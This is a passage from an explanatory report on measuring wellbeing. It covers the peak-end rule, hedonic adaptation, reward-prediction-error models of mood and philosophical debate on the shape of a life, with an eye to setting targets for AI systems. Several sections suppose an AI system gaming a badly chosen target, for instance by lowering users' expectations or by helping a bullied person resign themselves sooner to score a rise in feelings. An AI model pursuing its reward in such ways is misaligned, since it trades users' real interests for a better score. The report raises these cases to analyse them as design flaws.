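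They also tested the trend directly by adding the slope of each person's happiness over the four weeks, but this did not significantly improve the predictions. The test may have had little to detect if few participants were getting steadily happier or unhappier. Still, the result is consistent with the meta-analysis, which found that people's memories reflect little of a trend beyond the level at which it ends.

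Everyday life may differ from the laboratory because a day or a month is a collection of separate events. Miron-Shatz suggests that the peak-end rule might work better for cohesive experiences, such as a medical procedure. A conversation with an assistant is also short and has a clear ending, so a rating given just afterwards probably depends more on the peak and end than a monthly survey does. A designer who can ask only one question a month will still learn a good deal about the average, especially if the question refers people back to particular moments, as the question about average responses did.

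Measuring change from memory is riskier. Participants remembered being about a third of a standard deviation happier than they had reported at the time, and they also remembered more anxiety and stress. If an app took its baseline from momentary reports and its final score from a person's memory of the month, it would record a rise in happiness even when nothing had changed.

Using recall at both the start and the end avoids that mismatch, but recent days still get extra weight. Someone whose average mood was the same in two successive fortnights might appear to improve because the first ended badly and the second ended well. Horwitz, McCarthy and Sen (2024), in *A review of the peak-end rule in mental health contexts*, note that little research has examined how the rule affects recall of psychiatric symptoms, even though clinicians use such recall to track patients' progress.

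### Is a better memory worth more pain?

The students who chose the long cold-water trial broke temporal monotonicity, the principle that extra moments of pain can only make an experience worse and extra moments of pleasure can only make it better. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) wrote that this rule "has the force of a logical principle". Their argument for adding up moments starts from a course of painful daily injections. Anyone who thinks nine injections are worse than seven by the pain of two is already treating suffering as a sum.

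The peak-end rule also violates the principle for good experiences. If the steady profile of five 7s continues for two more days at 5, its total rises from 35 to 45, but the average of its best and last days falls from 7 to 6. A designer who rewarded a system for remembered evaluations would therefore give it a lower reward for adding two decent days.

Kahneman and colleagues concluded that choosing the long trial was a mistake. None of the students mentioned any advantage that justified the extra pain. Most said that the long trial had caused less discomfort overall, which can't be right, since it contained all the pain of the short one and more. Kahneman and colleagues also doubted that the students would have kept their hands in the slowly warming water if offered a dry towel after 60 seconds. The students chose the trial they remembered more favorably, without deciding that a better memory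 was worth 30 more seconds of pain.

The main reply is that people live with their memories and use them to make decisions. Redelmeier and colleagues argue for improving a patient's memory of a procedure because a bad memory is unpleasant in itself and can put people off treatment they need. They cite evidence that about 20% of women who refuse mammograms give the pain of earlier ones as their only reason. In their colonoscopy trial, the pain patients reported during the procedure did not predict whether they came back, but their memories of it did. Of those who ranked it the worst of eight unpleasant experiences, 45% had another colonoscopy, compared with 64% of those who ranked it the least bad.

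There are good reasons to care about memories, but a target based on the level of wellbeing over a long enough period already includes the distress of remembering a procedure and the benefits of catching a cancer early. Redelmeier and colleagues estimated that adding a milder ending to the procedure led to one more return visit for every nine patients treated who were otherwise unlikely to return. If those visits were medically useful, a few minutes of mild discomfort for nine people could easily be worth it.

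The two views lead to different conclusions when a memory has no further effects. Suppose a patient will never need another colonoscopy and will never think about this one again unless a researcher asks. Prolonging the procedure would improve the patient's answer to the researcher, but it is hard to see what else the patient would gain, so the total seems the better guide here.

It is less clear whose decision this should be. Kahneman and colleagues expected few patients to agree in advance to extra pain for a better memory. Yet people who have been through both versions tend to choose the longer one, and doctors normally trust a choice based on experience more than one based on a description. Kahneman and colleagues thought there might be no straightforward answer to which preference should count, but Perrett (1999) argued in *Preferring more pain to less* that the experiments create no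 serious ethical dilemma. At least in the cold-water experiment, the later choice arguably deserves less weight because it rested on a false belief about which trial had hurt more.

Judgments about life in general are harder to dismiss. Scharbert and colleagues argue that neither momentary nor remembered wellbeing is superior, and that giving extra weight to peaks and endings can be reasonable. Recent experiences can show how a person's situation has developed, and a rare crisis may teach someone more about themselves than many ordinary days. A person who has just come out of a depression has good reason to give the last week extra weight when judging how life is going, but not to conclude that the previous three weeks hurt less.

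## If people adapt to their circumstances, does change matter more than level?

Many feelings fade while their causes remain, which psychologists call adaptation. Someone who moves to a bigger flat may be delighted for a month and hardly notice the extra room after a year. If all feelings worked like this, people would stay happy only if their circumstances kept improving, and a designer might conclude that an AI system should target change in wellbeing rather than its level.

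Brickman and Campbell proposed the strongest version of this idea in 1971 and called it the hedonic treadmill. On their account, people judge each experience against what they are used to. Good experiences raise that standard and bad ones lower it, so people always drift back to feeling neutral. Luhmann and Intelisano (2018), in *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being*, quote one of Brickman and Campbell's odder conclusions, that "the happiest adult is one who had a moderately unhappy childhood".

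The best-known evidence came in 1978, when Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman compared 22 lottery winners and 29 people paralyzed in accidents with 22 people who had been through neither. The winners were not significantly happier than the comparison group. The accident victims were less happy than both other groups, but their average was above the midpoint of the scale. Many psychologists concluded that people adapt to almost anything.

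The study doesn't support that conclusion. The groups were too small to reveal a modest effect of winning. Diener, Lucas and Scollon calculated in *Beyond the hedonic treadmill* (2006) that the accident victims were 0.75 standard deviations less happy than the comparison group, which most psychologists would consider a large difference. The original study also had no measurements from before the events. People who take physical risks may be unusually happy to begin with, in which case the accidents reduced their happiness by more than the comparison suggests.

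### Following people for years

Panel studies avoid this problem by questioning the same people repeatedly, before and after an event. The German Socio-Economic Panel has asked people every year since 1984 how satisfied they are with their lives, on a scale from 0 to 10. In *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction*, Clark, Diener and colleagues (2008) analysed more than 130,000 answers from twenty years of the survey. They estimated the effect of unemployment separately for people in their first year out of work, their second, and so on up to five years or more, comparing each person's answers only with their own at other times. The later effects should shrink to zero if people adapt fully, and all the effects should be about the same size if they don't adapt. Clark and colleagues concluded that unemployment "starts off bad and pretty much stays bad", because the effects for men stayed much the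 same.

*The differential impact of major life events on cognitive and affective wellbeing* (Kettlewell, Morris and colleagues, 2019) followed people in Australia through a wider range of events between 2002 and 2016. It separated the effect of each event from the effects of other events around the same time, such as a house move after a divorce. The table combines its results with the German ones.

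| Event | Adaptation in life satisfaction | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Marriage | Full on average | Takes a few years |
| Birth of a child | Full | In Germany, satisfaction later falls below its starting point |
| Layoff | Full | The effect of the layoff itself, apart from any unemployment that follows |
| Widowhood | Full or nearly full | Estimates range from about two years to more than eight |
| Divorce or separation | Disputed | Full according to Clark and colleagues, absent according to Kettlewell and colleagues |
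| Retirement, large financial gain | Partial or absent | Satisfaction stays higher, but the improvement in mood is gone within two years |
| Unemployment | Little | Some adaptation among women after four years |
| Disability, serious injury or illness | Little or none | The drop is larger for more severe disability |
| Large financial loss | None | Over the four years after the loss |

The disability figures come from two national panels that followed people for an average of seven years before and seven years after they became disabled. According to Diener and colleagues, people with an official disability rating of 100% were 1.20 standard deviations less satisfied than before and showed very little sign of recovery.

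Studies may disagree about divorce partly because they use different baselines. Clark and colleagues found that men's satisfaction was already lower four years before a divorce, and women's two years before. Compared with those last unhappy years of marriage, life after a divorce looks like an improvement. Kettlewell and colleagues used a baseline of two to three years before the separation, which avoids the worst of this period but perhaps not all of it.

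Marriage shows why a designer should care about counterfactual gain. Like earlier researchers, Yap, Anusic and Lucas (2012, described in Luhmann and Intelisano) found that people who married returned to their earlier level of satisfaction. But similar people who stayed single became less satisfied over the same years, so the married people were probably better off than if they hadn't married. The comparison can't rule out hidden differences between people who marry and people who don't, but it shows that a return to baseline doesn't prove an event has stopped helping.

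Averages also hide large differences between people. Lucas, Clark and colleagues followed more than 24,000 people for 15 years in *Reexamining Adaptation and the Set Point Model of Happiness*. The people who reacted most positively to marriage tended to remain above their baseline many years later, while others became permanently less satisfied. The average returned to baseline partly because these two groups cancelled each other out.

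Diener and colleagues therefore kept the idea of adaptation but revised the treadmill theory. Most people return to a moderately happy state, not a neutral one, and some people's usual level is higher than others'. Pleasant feelings, unpleasant feelings and life satisfaction can move in different directions. A person's usual level can also change. Over 17 years of the German panel, 24% of people ended up significantly above or below where they had started. People also differ in how far they adapt to the same event.

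They also found that national wealth strongly predicts average wellbeing, while growth in wealth has inconsistent effects. If people adapted fully to their conditions, citizens of rich countries would be no happier than citizens of poor ones unless their countries were still getting richer. Rich countries differ from poor ones in many other ways, such as their respect for human rights, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of money, but the result is hard to explain if only changes matter.

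Adaptation also depends on which kind of wellbeing researchers measure. *Subjective well-being and adaptation to life events* (Luhmann, Hofmann and colleagues, 2012) combined 188 publications covering 65,911 people and found that most events had stronger and more consistent effects on life satisfaction than on feelings. In Kettlewell and colleagues' Australian data, marriage, retirement and childbirth raised life satisfaction overall but had no overall effect on feelings. The survey asked nine questions about mood and energy once a year, so it could have missed brief ups and downs that experience sampling would catch. Still, an app that tracked only mood might record no benefit from a marriage that made its user more satisfied with their life.

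*Navigating life's twists and turns* (2025) found that life events were less strongly linked to wellbeing the longer ago they had happened. That fits with adaptation, but the study compared different people at one point in time, so it can't show how any individual recovered.

### Mood as a response to surprise

Over minutes rather than years, there is better evidence that feelings follow change. In 2014, Rutledge and colleagues modelled the happiness ratings of people who repeatedly chose between a safe sum of money and a gamble. *Between Pleasure and Contentment* gives their equation, which we can write as:

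Happiness(t) = b₀ + b₁ Σ γ^(t−j) CR_j + b₂ Σ γ^(t−j) EV_j + b₃ Σ γ^(t−j) RPE_j

Here b₀ is the person's usual happiness. CR is the safe sum, if the person took it, and EV is the expected value of the gamble, if they chose that. RPE, the reward prediction error, is what the gamble paid minus its expected value. An even chance of £10 or nothing has an expected value of £5, so the error is +5 after a win and −5 after a loss. The forgetting factor, γ, lies between 0 and 1 and makes older rounds count for less. If γ is ½, a surprise has half its original effect one round later and a quarter two rounds later.

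*Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics* (2026) tested a version of this equation on four datasets. That version explained 64% to 69% of the variation in people's ratings in three of them and 47% in the fourth, a clinical sample. In all four, prediction errors had more weight than expected values.

A prediction error measures surprise, not improvement. Someone who expects a pay rise of £1,000 and gets £500 is better paid than before but has a negative prediction error. In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, Blain and Rutledge (2020) separated the chance of a reward from its size and found that happiness depended on whether a reward was more or less likely than people had thought. It did not depend in this way on the size of the reward, which taught people nothing useful for later choices.

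Eldar and colleagues (2016), in *Mood as Representation of Momentum*, argue that mood reflects the cumulative effect of recent surprises. If outcomes keep beating expectations, things are probably getting better, and a good mood represents that momentum. In models of this kind, mood approaches the rate at which rewards are increasing or decreasing, according to *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of mood* (2026). Mood also affects how people perceive what happens next. In experiments described in *Misperceiving Momentum* (2024), people prone to elevated moods had stronger brain responses to rewards when they were in a good mood and weaker ones when they were in a bad mood.

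These findings come mostly from games with small sums of money. A lost gamble is over in seconds, whereas someone with chronic pain has a new painful experience every day, so we can't infer much about adaptation to chronic pain from how quickly people adapt to losing a gamble.

In *The pursuit of happiness*, Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022) asked why people have feelings that depend on expectations and comparisons. They simulated simple learning agents that searched a grid for food. They measured each agent's success by the total reward it collected from the environment, mainly by being where the food was. But the reward it learned from could also include how far the outcome exceeded the agent's expectation and how far it exceeded a fixed aspiration level.

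In a small grid where the food stayed put, agents that learned only by comparing rewards with the aspiration level averaged 2,097 points, against 1,322 for agents that learned from the food alone. Every place without food fell short of the aspiration level, so they moved on to places they hadn't tried. When the food moved every 1,250 steps, agents that used both expectations and comparisons scored 2,846, against 840 for those that used neither. If an agent's happiness is the reward it learns from, as the researchers assumed, the more successful agents were also less happy.

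Dubey and colleagues still judged every agent by the total reward it collected, which is a level target. Disappointment was useful only because it helped agents collect more reward. If human feelings evolved for a similar reason, their sensitivity to change is evidence of how people learn, but it doesn't show that change makes people's lives good.

### A worked example of adaptation

A simple model shows what adaptation implies for targeting the level of a person's wellbeing. Let h be how a person feels, c their circumstances and a what they are used to, so that h = c − a. When h is zero, the person feels neutral. After each period, a moves halfway towards c. Frederick and Loewenstein proposed a more general version of this rule in 1999, in which people can adapt at any speed.

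Suppose a person is used to circumstances of 4 and something raises them to 8 for good.

| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circumstances, c | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| What the person is used to, a | 4 | 6 | 7 | 7.5 |
| Feeling, h | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

The pleasure halves each period even though the circumstances stay the same. If circumstances instead rise by 1 every period, the gap between c and a halves and then grows by 1 each time. It settles at 2, because halving 2 and adding 1 gives 2 again. On these assumptions, a person keeps feeling good only if their circumstances keep improving.

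We can also work out how much each period's circumstances contribute to the total of a person's feelings. An extra point of circumstances in the last period adds 1 to the total. An extra point in the period before also adds 1 at the time, but it raises what the person is used to by ½ in the last period, so its net contribution is ½. One period earlier, the extra point costs ½ and then ¼, which leaves ¼. The total is therefore:

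Total feeling = c_T + ½ c_(T−1) + ¼ c_(T−2) + … − a constant

The constant depends only on the number of periods and what the person was used to at the start. In the table above, the weighted circumstances add up to 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15. Subtracting the constant, 7.5, leaves 7.5, which is the sum of the four feelings.

The three profiles from the start of this report show the effect if we now treat their numbers as circumstances and assume that each person is initially used to a level of 4.

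| Circumstances | Feelings | Total feeling | Total without adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady: 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 3, 1.5, 0.75, 0.38, 0.19 | 5.8 | 15 |
| Rising: 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | −2, 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75 | 2.25 | 0 |
| Falling: 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 | 2, 0, −1, −1.5, −1.75 | −2.25 | 0 |

With adaptation, the rising circumstances score 4.5 points higher than the falling ones, even though a target for the level of feelings doesn't depend on their order. The steady circumstances still score highest over five days, but the rising ones would overtake them on day seven if they kept climbing by 1 a day.

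An extra point on the last day looks valuable partly because the count stops before the disappointment begins. If the person then returned to their old circumstances and the count continued, later losses of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on would eventually cancel the whole benefit. A lasting one-point improvement adds 2 points of feeling in the long run. A system that targets level over a short horizon would therefore overvalue brief treats.

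### Counting improvement twice

Suppose a designer's score is the sum of a person's daily feelings plus a bonus equal to the rise in feelings from the first day to the last. If circumstances on the last day of the rising profile go up from 6 to 7, that day's feeling goes up by 1. The sum and the bonus each rise by 1, so the score rises by 2 for one point of extra pleasure. Where adaptation is strong, a target based on the level of feelings already favours circumstances that improve over time, and the bonus counts the same benefit again.

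The bonus can also penalize a system after someone's circumstances improve. When circumstances rose to 8 and stayed there, feelings fell from 4 to 0.5. A system that took its first measurement just after the improvement would lose 3.5 points for that fall. And if someone's circumstances rise by 1 every day, the bonus disappears once their feelings settle at 2. To keep earning it, the system would have to make their circumstances improve faster and faster, or keep lowering their expectations.

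A better response to adaptation may be to slow it down. If a moved only a quarter of the way towards c each period, the change from 4 to 8 would eventually add up to 16 points of feeling instead of 8. Luhmann and Intelisano describe a theory that people adapt more slowly when good experiences vary and when they take time to appreciate them, and a short study found some initial support for it. An assistant with a level target would therefore have a reason to suggest a different walk each weekend, even if the target included no bonus for improvement.

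The model is wrong for many of the most serious events, though, because people don't fully adapt to them. Frederick and Loewenstein allowed for this by adding a constant for things that feel good or bad no matter how used to them a person is. We can get a similar effect by letting a quarter of feeling depend on circumstances alone and three quarters on the gap between circumstances and what the person is used to. The weights, starting from the last period, are then 1, 0.63, 0.44 and so on, never falling below 0.25. Every year of unemployment or disability still counts, however long ago it began. If someone doesn't adapt at all, every period has a weight of 1, and a change target would ignore most of what they are going through.

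### Contentment in bad conditions

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum raise a different problem for any target based on feelings or desires. People who have been poor, ill or mistreated for years may learn to want little and to enjoy small comforts. Their contentment can hide how deprived they are. Nussbaum discusses women in India who accepted malnutrition or a husband's violence as a normal part of a woman's life.

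One reply is that people adapt to hardship less completely than the objection requires. Disability, long unemployment and financial loss continue to reduce life satisfaction, and people in poor countries report lower wellbeing than people in rich ones. Diener and colleagues warn against treating a score above neutral as proof that someone has adapted, because most people score above neutral and the person might have scored higher in better conditions. However, panel studies mostly follow people who remember better circumstances. They can't measure how much a lifelong deprivation has lowered someone's wellbeing, because there is no earlier period without it for comparison.

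A hedonist can argue that if someone really feels good, their life is going well in the way that matters, and that poverty is bad because of the suffering it causes. Sen and Nussbaum would answer that being healthy, educated and safe from violence matters for people even if they don't miss these things. The two sides disagree about what wellbeing is, so better measurements of feelings won't resolve the dispute.

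Another risk is dismissing contentment that people have good reason to feel. Outsiders often expect disabled people to be more miserable than they are, which Diener and colleagues attribute to errors in predicting feelings. A person who has found new friends and interests since losing their sight has done more than lower their standards. Diener and colleagues say that distinguishing such active coping from passive acceptance is an important challenge for research.

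Dubey and colleagues describe a simulated agent with an aspiration level so low that even a place without food felt slightly rewarding. It would probably stay there, content, and never find the food. This suggests that acceptance does the most damage when something better is within reach and the person has stopped looking for it.

A change target on feelings would make this problem worse. Suppose someone is used to circumstances at level 8, and a new manager's bullying lowers the level to 4. In the model, their feelings run −4, −2, −1, −0.5, a rise of 3.5 points even though the bullying hasn't stopped. An assistant that helped the person resign themselves to the bullying sooner would get its reward sooner. After a bereavement, the same help might be what the person needs. To tell the two cases apart, a designer has to record people's circumstances as well as their feelings, and the assistant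 has to find out which of those circumstances can change.

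## Is a life that improves better for the person who lives it?

Psychologists can find out whether people like improvement and how it makes them feel, but their experiments can't settle whether improvement makes a life better for the person living it beyond those feelings. Philosophers have argued about this mostly by comparing two lives from Velleman's *Well-Being and Time*, one rising and one falling, with the same total of momentary wellbeing. According to the shape-of-a-life hypothesis, the rising life is better.

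Velleman claims only that a reasonable person could judge the rising life better. This is already a problem for additivism, because if wellbeing simply adds up, anyone who makes that judgment has made an arithmetic mistake.

Velleman also appeals to how we read biographies. If wellbeing added up, each happy year would raise the lowest total a life could end with, and each miserable year would lower the highest. Yet nobody who has read a biography's opening chapters thinks of its subject as already fifteen years ahead or behind. We know how well the childhood went, but the value of the life still seems almost entirely undecided. Someone who thinks wellbeing does add up can reply that their view also leaves it undecided, because fifteen years are a small part of a long life and later years can easily outweigh them.

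### How later events change earlier ones

Velleman thinks people care about what an event means in the story of a life, and later events can change that meaning. He doesn't think the slope itself makes the rising life better. Suppose a politician who knows nothing about their own life can choose to have ten years of success in either their thirties or their fifties. Velleman suspects the politician would be indifferent. The choice would start to matter if the later success came at the end of a long climb and the earlier one came just before a fall.

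In Velleman's main example, two people suffer the same tragedy. One learns from it, and the other goes on to read an encyclopedia. They may be equally well off at every moment, but most people think it especially important to learn something from the tragedy itself. Velleman argues that this is because the encyclopedia only offsets the misfortune, while the lesson redeems it by giving it a useful place in the person's life.

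The same contrast appears between two people who each spend ten years in an unhappy marriage. One works through the problems with their spouse and becomes happy. The other divorces, immediately remarries happily and regards the first marriage as a dead loss. Even if both are equally well off from day to day, Velleman thinks the first has the better life, because the bad years led to the good ones. Similarly, a politician's years of struggle might end either in an election victory or in a lottery win and early retirement. Both endings could improve the politician's wellbeing by the same amount, but only the election victory makes the struggle worthwhile.

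The lives in each pair have the same profile, so any bonus for slope would be the same for both. Velleman concludes that no formula applied to a person's momentary wellbeing can give the value of their life, even one that takes account of order. Measuring that value would require knowing what happened and how the events were connected.

One worry is that this view gives people a reason to stay in bad marriages, so that the unhappy years won't have been wasted. Velleman can reply that persevering redeems those years only if the marriage does become happy. But the chance of redeeming them is still a reason to stay, and it could lead someone to take a poor gamble.

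### Rival explanations

Velleman built on an essay by Michael Slote, who thinks that how much something counts depends on the stage of life at which it happens. We rarely think that a fulfilled adult has had a bad life because they were miserable at school, or that childhood prizes make up for a wretched middle age. Bramble reports that Slote gives most weight to a person's prime and very little to childhood and old age. Slote also suggests that good things may count for more simply because they come later.

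Slote's view fits many of our judgments about biographies, but the case of the indifferent politician is evidence against a general preference for later success. Velleman adds that if early years merely counted for less, a happy enough childhood could make up for any later disaster, which seems wrong.

Joshua Glasgow holds that improvement is good in itself and decline is bad in itself. *The Significance of a Life's Shape* (Dorsey 2015) quotes his example of Dora, who loses a loved one. The loss and the sadness that follows are both bad for Dora, but Glasgow thinks there is a further harm: "It is bad to be worse off than you used to be." On this view, the value of improvement doesn't depend on how the events of a life fit together as a story. Frances Kamm holds a similar view, and argues that improvement is better than decline even when later events redeem earlier ones equally in both lives.

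Very short lives give Glasgow's view some support. Fletcher, in *All's Well That Ends Well?*, considers young children with conditions that will soon kill them. They have no long-term projects and never reach their prime, yet their lives still seem better if they improve than if they get worse.

Dorsey thinks that an upward slope is a sign of something valuable. He compares O. J. Simpson, who went from sporting fame to prison, with an invented mirror image called J. O. Nospmis, who goes from prison to a celebrated career as a basketball coach. Nospmis's life seems to have something that Simpson's lacks, even if Simpson never minded the fall and neither ever wanted a life with a particular shape. Dorsey thinks this is because lives that rise usually contain successful long-term projects, while lives that fall often contain failed ones.

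Improvement over time can be a misleading sign of a better life. John Riggins, an American football player, peaked at 33, while Jack McKeon won baseball's World Series as a manager in his seventies. Dorsey sees no reason to prefer McKeon's life just because its high point came later. Both men succeeded at what they set out to do, and an early peak is normal for a football player.

### Is it the ending that counts?

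Fletcher points out that you can make a life rise by making its beginning worse, which is a problem for anyone who thinks a rise adds value. Suppose a couple expecting a child know that the child's adult life will be pretty good wherever the family lives. They move from a nice town to an underwhelming one, solely to give the child's life an upward slope. Fletcher thinks they have no reason at all to do this, but they would have some reason if a rise were good in itself.

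Glasgow replies that the value of a slope may always be smaller than the difference in wellbeing between its two ends. The parents would then have a reason to move, but the harm to the child's early years would always outweigh it. Fletcher finds this suspiciously convenient and suggests that if any loss of wellbeing outweighs the value of a slope, slopes may have no value at all.

A simple formula shows that Glasgow's condition is less restrictive than this suggests. The rising profile (2, 3, 4, 5, 6) and the falling one (6, 5, 4, 3, 2) can represent wellbeing at five stages of a life. The formula adds k points to the total for every point by which the last stage is better than the first, and subtracts k for every point by which it is worse. Lowering the first stage by 1 reduces the total by 1 and adds k, so it always makes the life worse overall if k is less than 1. If k is ½, the rising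 life is worth 20 + 2 = 22 and the falling one 20 − 2 = 18. If the falling life's middle stage were 7 instead of 4, its total would be 23, but it would be worth only 21, still less than the rising life. Improvement can therefore outweigh a higher total without ever giving parents sufficient reason to make a childhood worse. But they would still have some reason to do so, and Fletcher denies that they have any.

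Fletcher proposes instead that wellbeing at the end of life counts for more than wellbeing at any other time. The difference from Glasgow's view is clearest if we write both views as weights on the five stages.

| View | Weight on first stage | Weight on middle stages | Weight on last stage | Rising life | Falling life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple total | 1 | 1 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Glasgow, with k at ½ | ½ | 1 | 1½ | 22 | 18 |
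| Fletcher, with the same bonus for the end | 1 | 1 | 1½ | 23 | 21 |

Both views favour the rising life. But on Fletcher's view a good beginning keeps its full weight, so nothing is gained by spoiling it.

To support this view, Fletcher imagines two strangers in equal agony, one in the middle of life and the other about to die, and only one dose of painkiller. Fletcher would give it to the dying stranger. Pain at the very end of life has no after-effects, which ought to make it less important, so the preference suggests that endings have special weight. Fletcher also compares lives to novels, which a bad ending can ruin more easily than a bad chapter in the middle.

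The main problem with the view is that extra time can make a good life worse even if that time is pleasant. With the weights in the table, a life of five stages at 7 is worth 38.5. Adding a sixth stage at 2, which then becomes the ending, lowers its value to 38. Fletcher accepts this, since some people would rather die than go through a long decline, even a tolerable one. In Diener and colleagues' survey, the people who rated short wonderful lives above longer ones made a similar judgment. Fletcher thinks the special period may be as short as a person's last conscious hours, so this problem would mostly arise close to death.

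### The Dual Theory

In *Wasted Potential*, Masny (2022) argues for the Dual Theory, on which how good a life is depends on the person's wellbeing and on how far they realise their potential. In Masny's preferred version, the value of a life is the person's wellbeing minus the wellbeing they could have had but didn't.

Masny applies the theory to two possible careers for a philosopher named Adam. In one, Adam writes a brilliant article soon after graduate school and never matches it. In the other, he starts with an ordinary article and gets steadily better. The brilliant early article shows that Adam could already do excellent work, so each weaker article after it is a missed opportunity. When the weaker work comes first, it is probably the best he can do at the time.

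Our profiles can represent the two careers. If the falling Adam could have stayed at 6 throughout, his shortfalls are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and his life is worth 20 − 10 = 10. If the rising Adam was always doing as well as possible, he has no shortfall and his life is worth 20. An athlete whose abilities decline with age could have the same falling profile without any shortfall, so that life would also be worth 20. Masny therefore agrees with Dorsey that an early peak isn't always a misfortune.

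The theory has odd results when nobody knows about the lost potential. In *Not Living My Best Life* (Fletcher 2024), Megan has a good life in an age before football, which she could have played better than anyone in history. Her sister has an equally good life but lacks the talent. If both have a wellbeing of 10, but Megan could have reached 25 and her sister 12, the theory implies that Megan's life is worth −5 and her sister's is worth 8. Yet we can regret what Megan missed without thinking that her life was worse than her sister's. Fletcher also points out that we could hardly ever know that someone's life had gone well if we first had to know how well it could have gone. I think these objections are strong only against counting potential in addition to wellbeing, since wasted talent can make people unhappy.

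### The case against

The hedonist Fred Feldman thinks that people who prefer the rising life are confused. *It's Not the Slope that Matters* (Hersch and Weltman, 2024) presents his argument as a dilemma. If people notice that their lives are improving, they may feel extra pleasure or pride, but then the rising life has a higher total, so the comparison is unfair. If they don't notice, it is hard to see how the improvement benefits them. Feldman also suspects that we confuse the pleasure of contemplating a rising life with the pleasure of living one.

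Glasgow replies that Feldman leaves out people who notice and care about the direction of their lives but still have equal totals. For example, one person might enjoy seeing life improve but have a bad back that cancels out the extra pleasure, while another might be upset by a decline but have fewer aches, so that the totals match. A hedonist has to say that these two lives are equally good. Many people would still prefer the improving one, and extra pleasure can't be the reason, because the totals already include it. The example doesn't prove Feldman wrong, since a hedonist can accept that the lives are equal, but it is a fairer test than either half of the dilemma.

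We may also not really believe that the totals are equal. We may assume that adults' joys and miseries are more intense than children's, so that a happy old age outweighs a happy childhood. Velleman doubts this, because people asked to explain their preference would probably just say that an improving life is better than a worsening one. But people can't always tell what is influencing them. In the experiments on sequences, some participants probably expected trends to continue even when the researchers had told them otherwise.

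Hersch and Weltman offer a more specific explanation. After day three of our profiles, someone with the rising one has 5 + 6 = 11 points to come, while someone with the falling one has 3 + 2 = 5. At any point, it makes sense to want the rest of the rising life, because it contains more wellbeing. It also makes sense to want one's worst times to be in the past. Neither wish is about shape, and neither gives us a reason to rank one completed life above the other. These wishes explain much of the appeal of rising lives, but not why lives with identical profiles, like those in Velleman's two marriages, can seem unequal.

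Hersch and Weltman also imagine a genie who offers to replace five past years of suffering with five years of happiness. A happy person would be foolish to refuse just because the change would make their life improve less over time. This is a good argument against prioritizing improvement over total wellbeing, but Glasgow can accept it, since the genie's offer raises total wellbeing by more than the lost improvement could be worth.

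The last objection is that it is unclear when an upward slope would be good for someone. Campbell (2015), in *When the Shape of a Life Matters*, doubts that anything can be good or bad for us without being so at some particular time. It would be strange for a doctor to tell you that you had suffered a serious harm but that it had never made you worse off and never would. Campbell distinguishes two meanings of "the shape of a life" and argues that shape can benefit us in only one of these senses, and that it does so at particular moments.

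Velleman would reply that people live moment by moment but also care about their lives as wholes, so they have two kinds of interest. A better arrangement of the same moments can make a life better for the person living it, just as a fairer distribution of the same goods can make a society better. Dorsey avoids the problem by placing the extra value in the moments themselves. Receiving a sports trophy is better for someone who has trained for years than for someone who is handed it by mistake. If we score moments this way, the value of a life can still be the total of their scores, provided we know enough about each moment's place in the person's life. Bramble, who thinks that only whole lives can go well or badly, would reject Campbell's demand for a particular time.

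### Hours and months

Most of these arguments are about whole lives. To test whether they apply to shorter periods, Dorsey compares two weekends. In the lost weekend, you have a great time watching football with a friend on Friday, drink too much, feel awful on Saturday and feel slightly better on Sunday. In the found weekend, you are hung over on Friday after drinking on Thursday, feel slightly better on Saturday and have a great time on Sunday. Dorsey thinks neither weekend is better if the highs and lows are the same.

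Glasgow accepts that the found weekend is better, because it contains an improvement. Dorsey thinks it would be arbitrary to avoid this conclusion by limiting the value of shape to whole lives. Even for a person who existed only from Friday to Sunday, Dorsey sees no advantage in the found weekend. Fletcher disagrees about that person, since a very short life is still a whole life and it seems better for it to end well. For everyone else, a weekend is only part of a life, and how it ends matters less than how the life ends.

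A weekend when you are ill first and well on Sunday is certainly more attractive to plan than the reverse, but that may be because you can look forward to Sunday while you are ill. Each weekend's total wellbeing is supposed to include that pleasure already. Once it does, I can see little other reason to prefer the improving weekend, which suggests that the order of good and bad days has very little value in itself over such a short period.

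Velleman's account can apply to shorter periods when the events in them are connected. A pianist might struggle with a difficult passage for an hour and finally play it well, and that success makes the struggle worthwhile. On Dorsey's account, the hour matters mainly because it belongs to a longer project of learning the piano, so an hour that ended in frustration could be just as valuable if it helped the pianist play the piece a month later. Neither account gives a reason to value a rise in the pianist's mood for its own sake.

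### Improvement that someone else arranges

Suppose a friend plans a month of films for you, one each evening. The friend knows exactly how much you will enjoy each film and orders them from worst to best. The order doesn't change how much you enjoy any of them, and you neither notice the pattern nor want one. Has your friend done you any good by choosing this order?

Dorsey describes a more extreme version, in which two people spend their entire lives attached to machines that give them pleasure and nothing else. Twice a year, software raises one person's pleasure and lowers the other's, so that they end up with the same total. Dorsey can't see how the order could matter, and Masny agrees, because neither person has realised more of their potential than the other. In Dorsey's more ordinary example, two people with equally successful lives drink a glass of red wine every week. One enjoys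 the wine a little more each year and the other a little less. It seems odd to say that the first has a better life.

Fletcher thinks the machines distort our judgment because they produce only pleasure. The order might seem to matter after all if one person's life began with pain and the other's ended with the same amount. That is a reason to protect people from pain at the end of their lives, but it wouldn't help your friend choose films for an ordinary month.

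| What makes improvement valuable | Does a rising month have extra value? | Does it have extra value if someone merely reordered the pleasures? |
|---|---|---|
| Good things count for more in one's prime (Slote) | No, if the whole month falls within one stage of life | No |
| Good things count for more when they come later (Slote, on one reading) | Yes | Yes |
| Gains are good in themselves (Glasgow) | Yes | Yes |
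| Later events give meaning to earlier ones (Velleman) | Only if the events are connected in the right way | No |
| Improvement is a sign of successful projects (Dorsey) | Only if the month is part of such a project | No |
| The end of life has extra weight (Fletcher) | Only if the person dies at the end of it | Only if it improves their last hours |
| Realising potential counts (Masny) | Only if the person makes fuller use of their potential | No |
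| People want their lives to improve | Only if this person does | Only if this person wants such an order |

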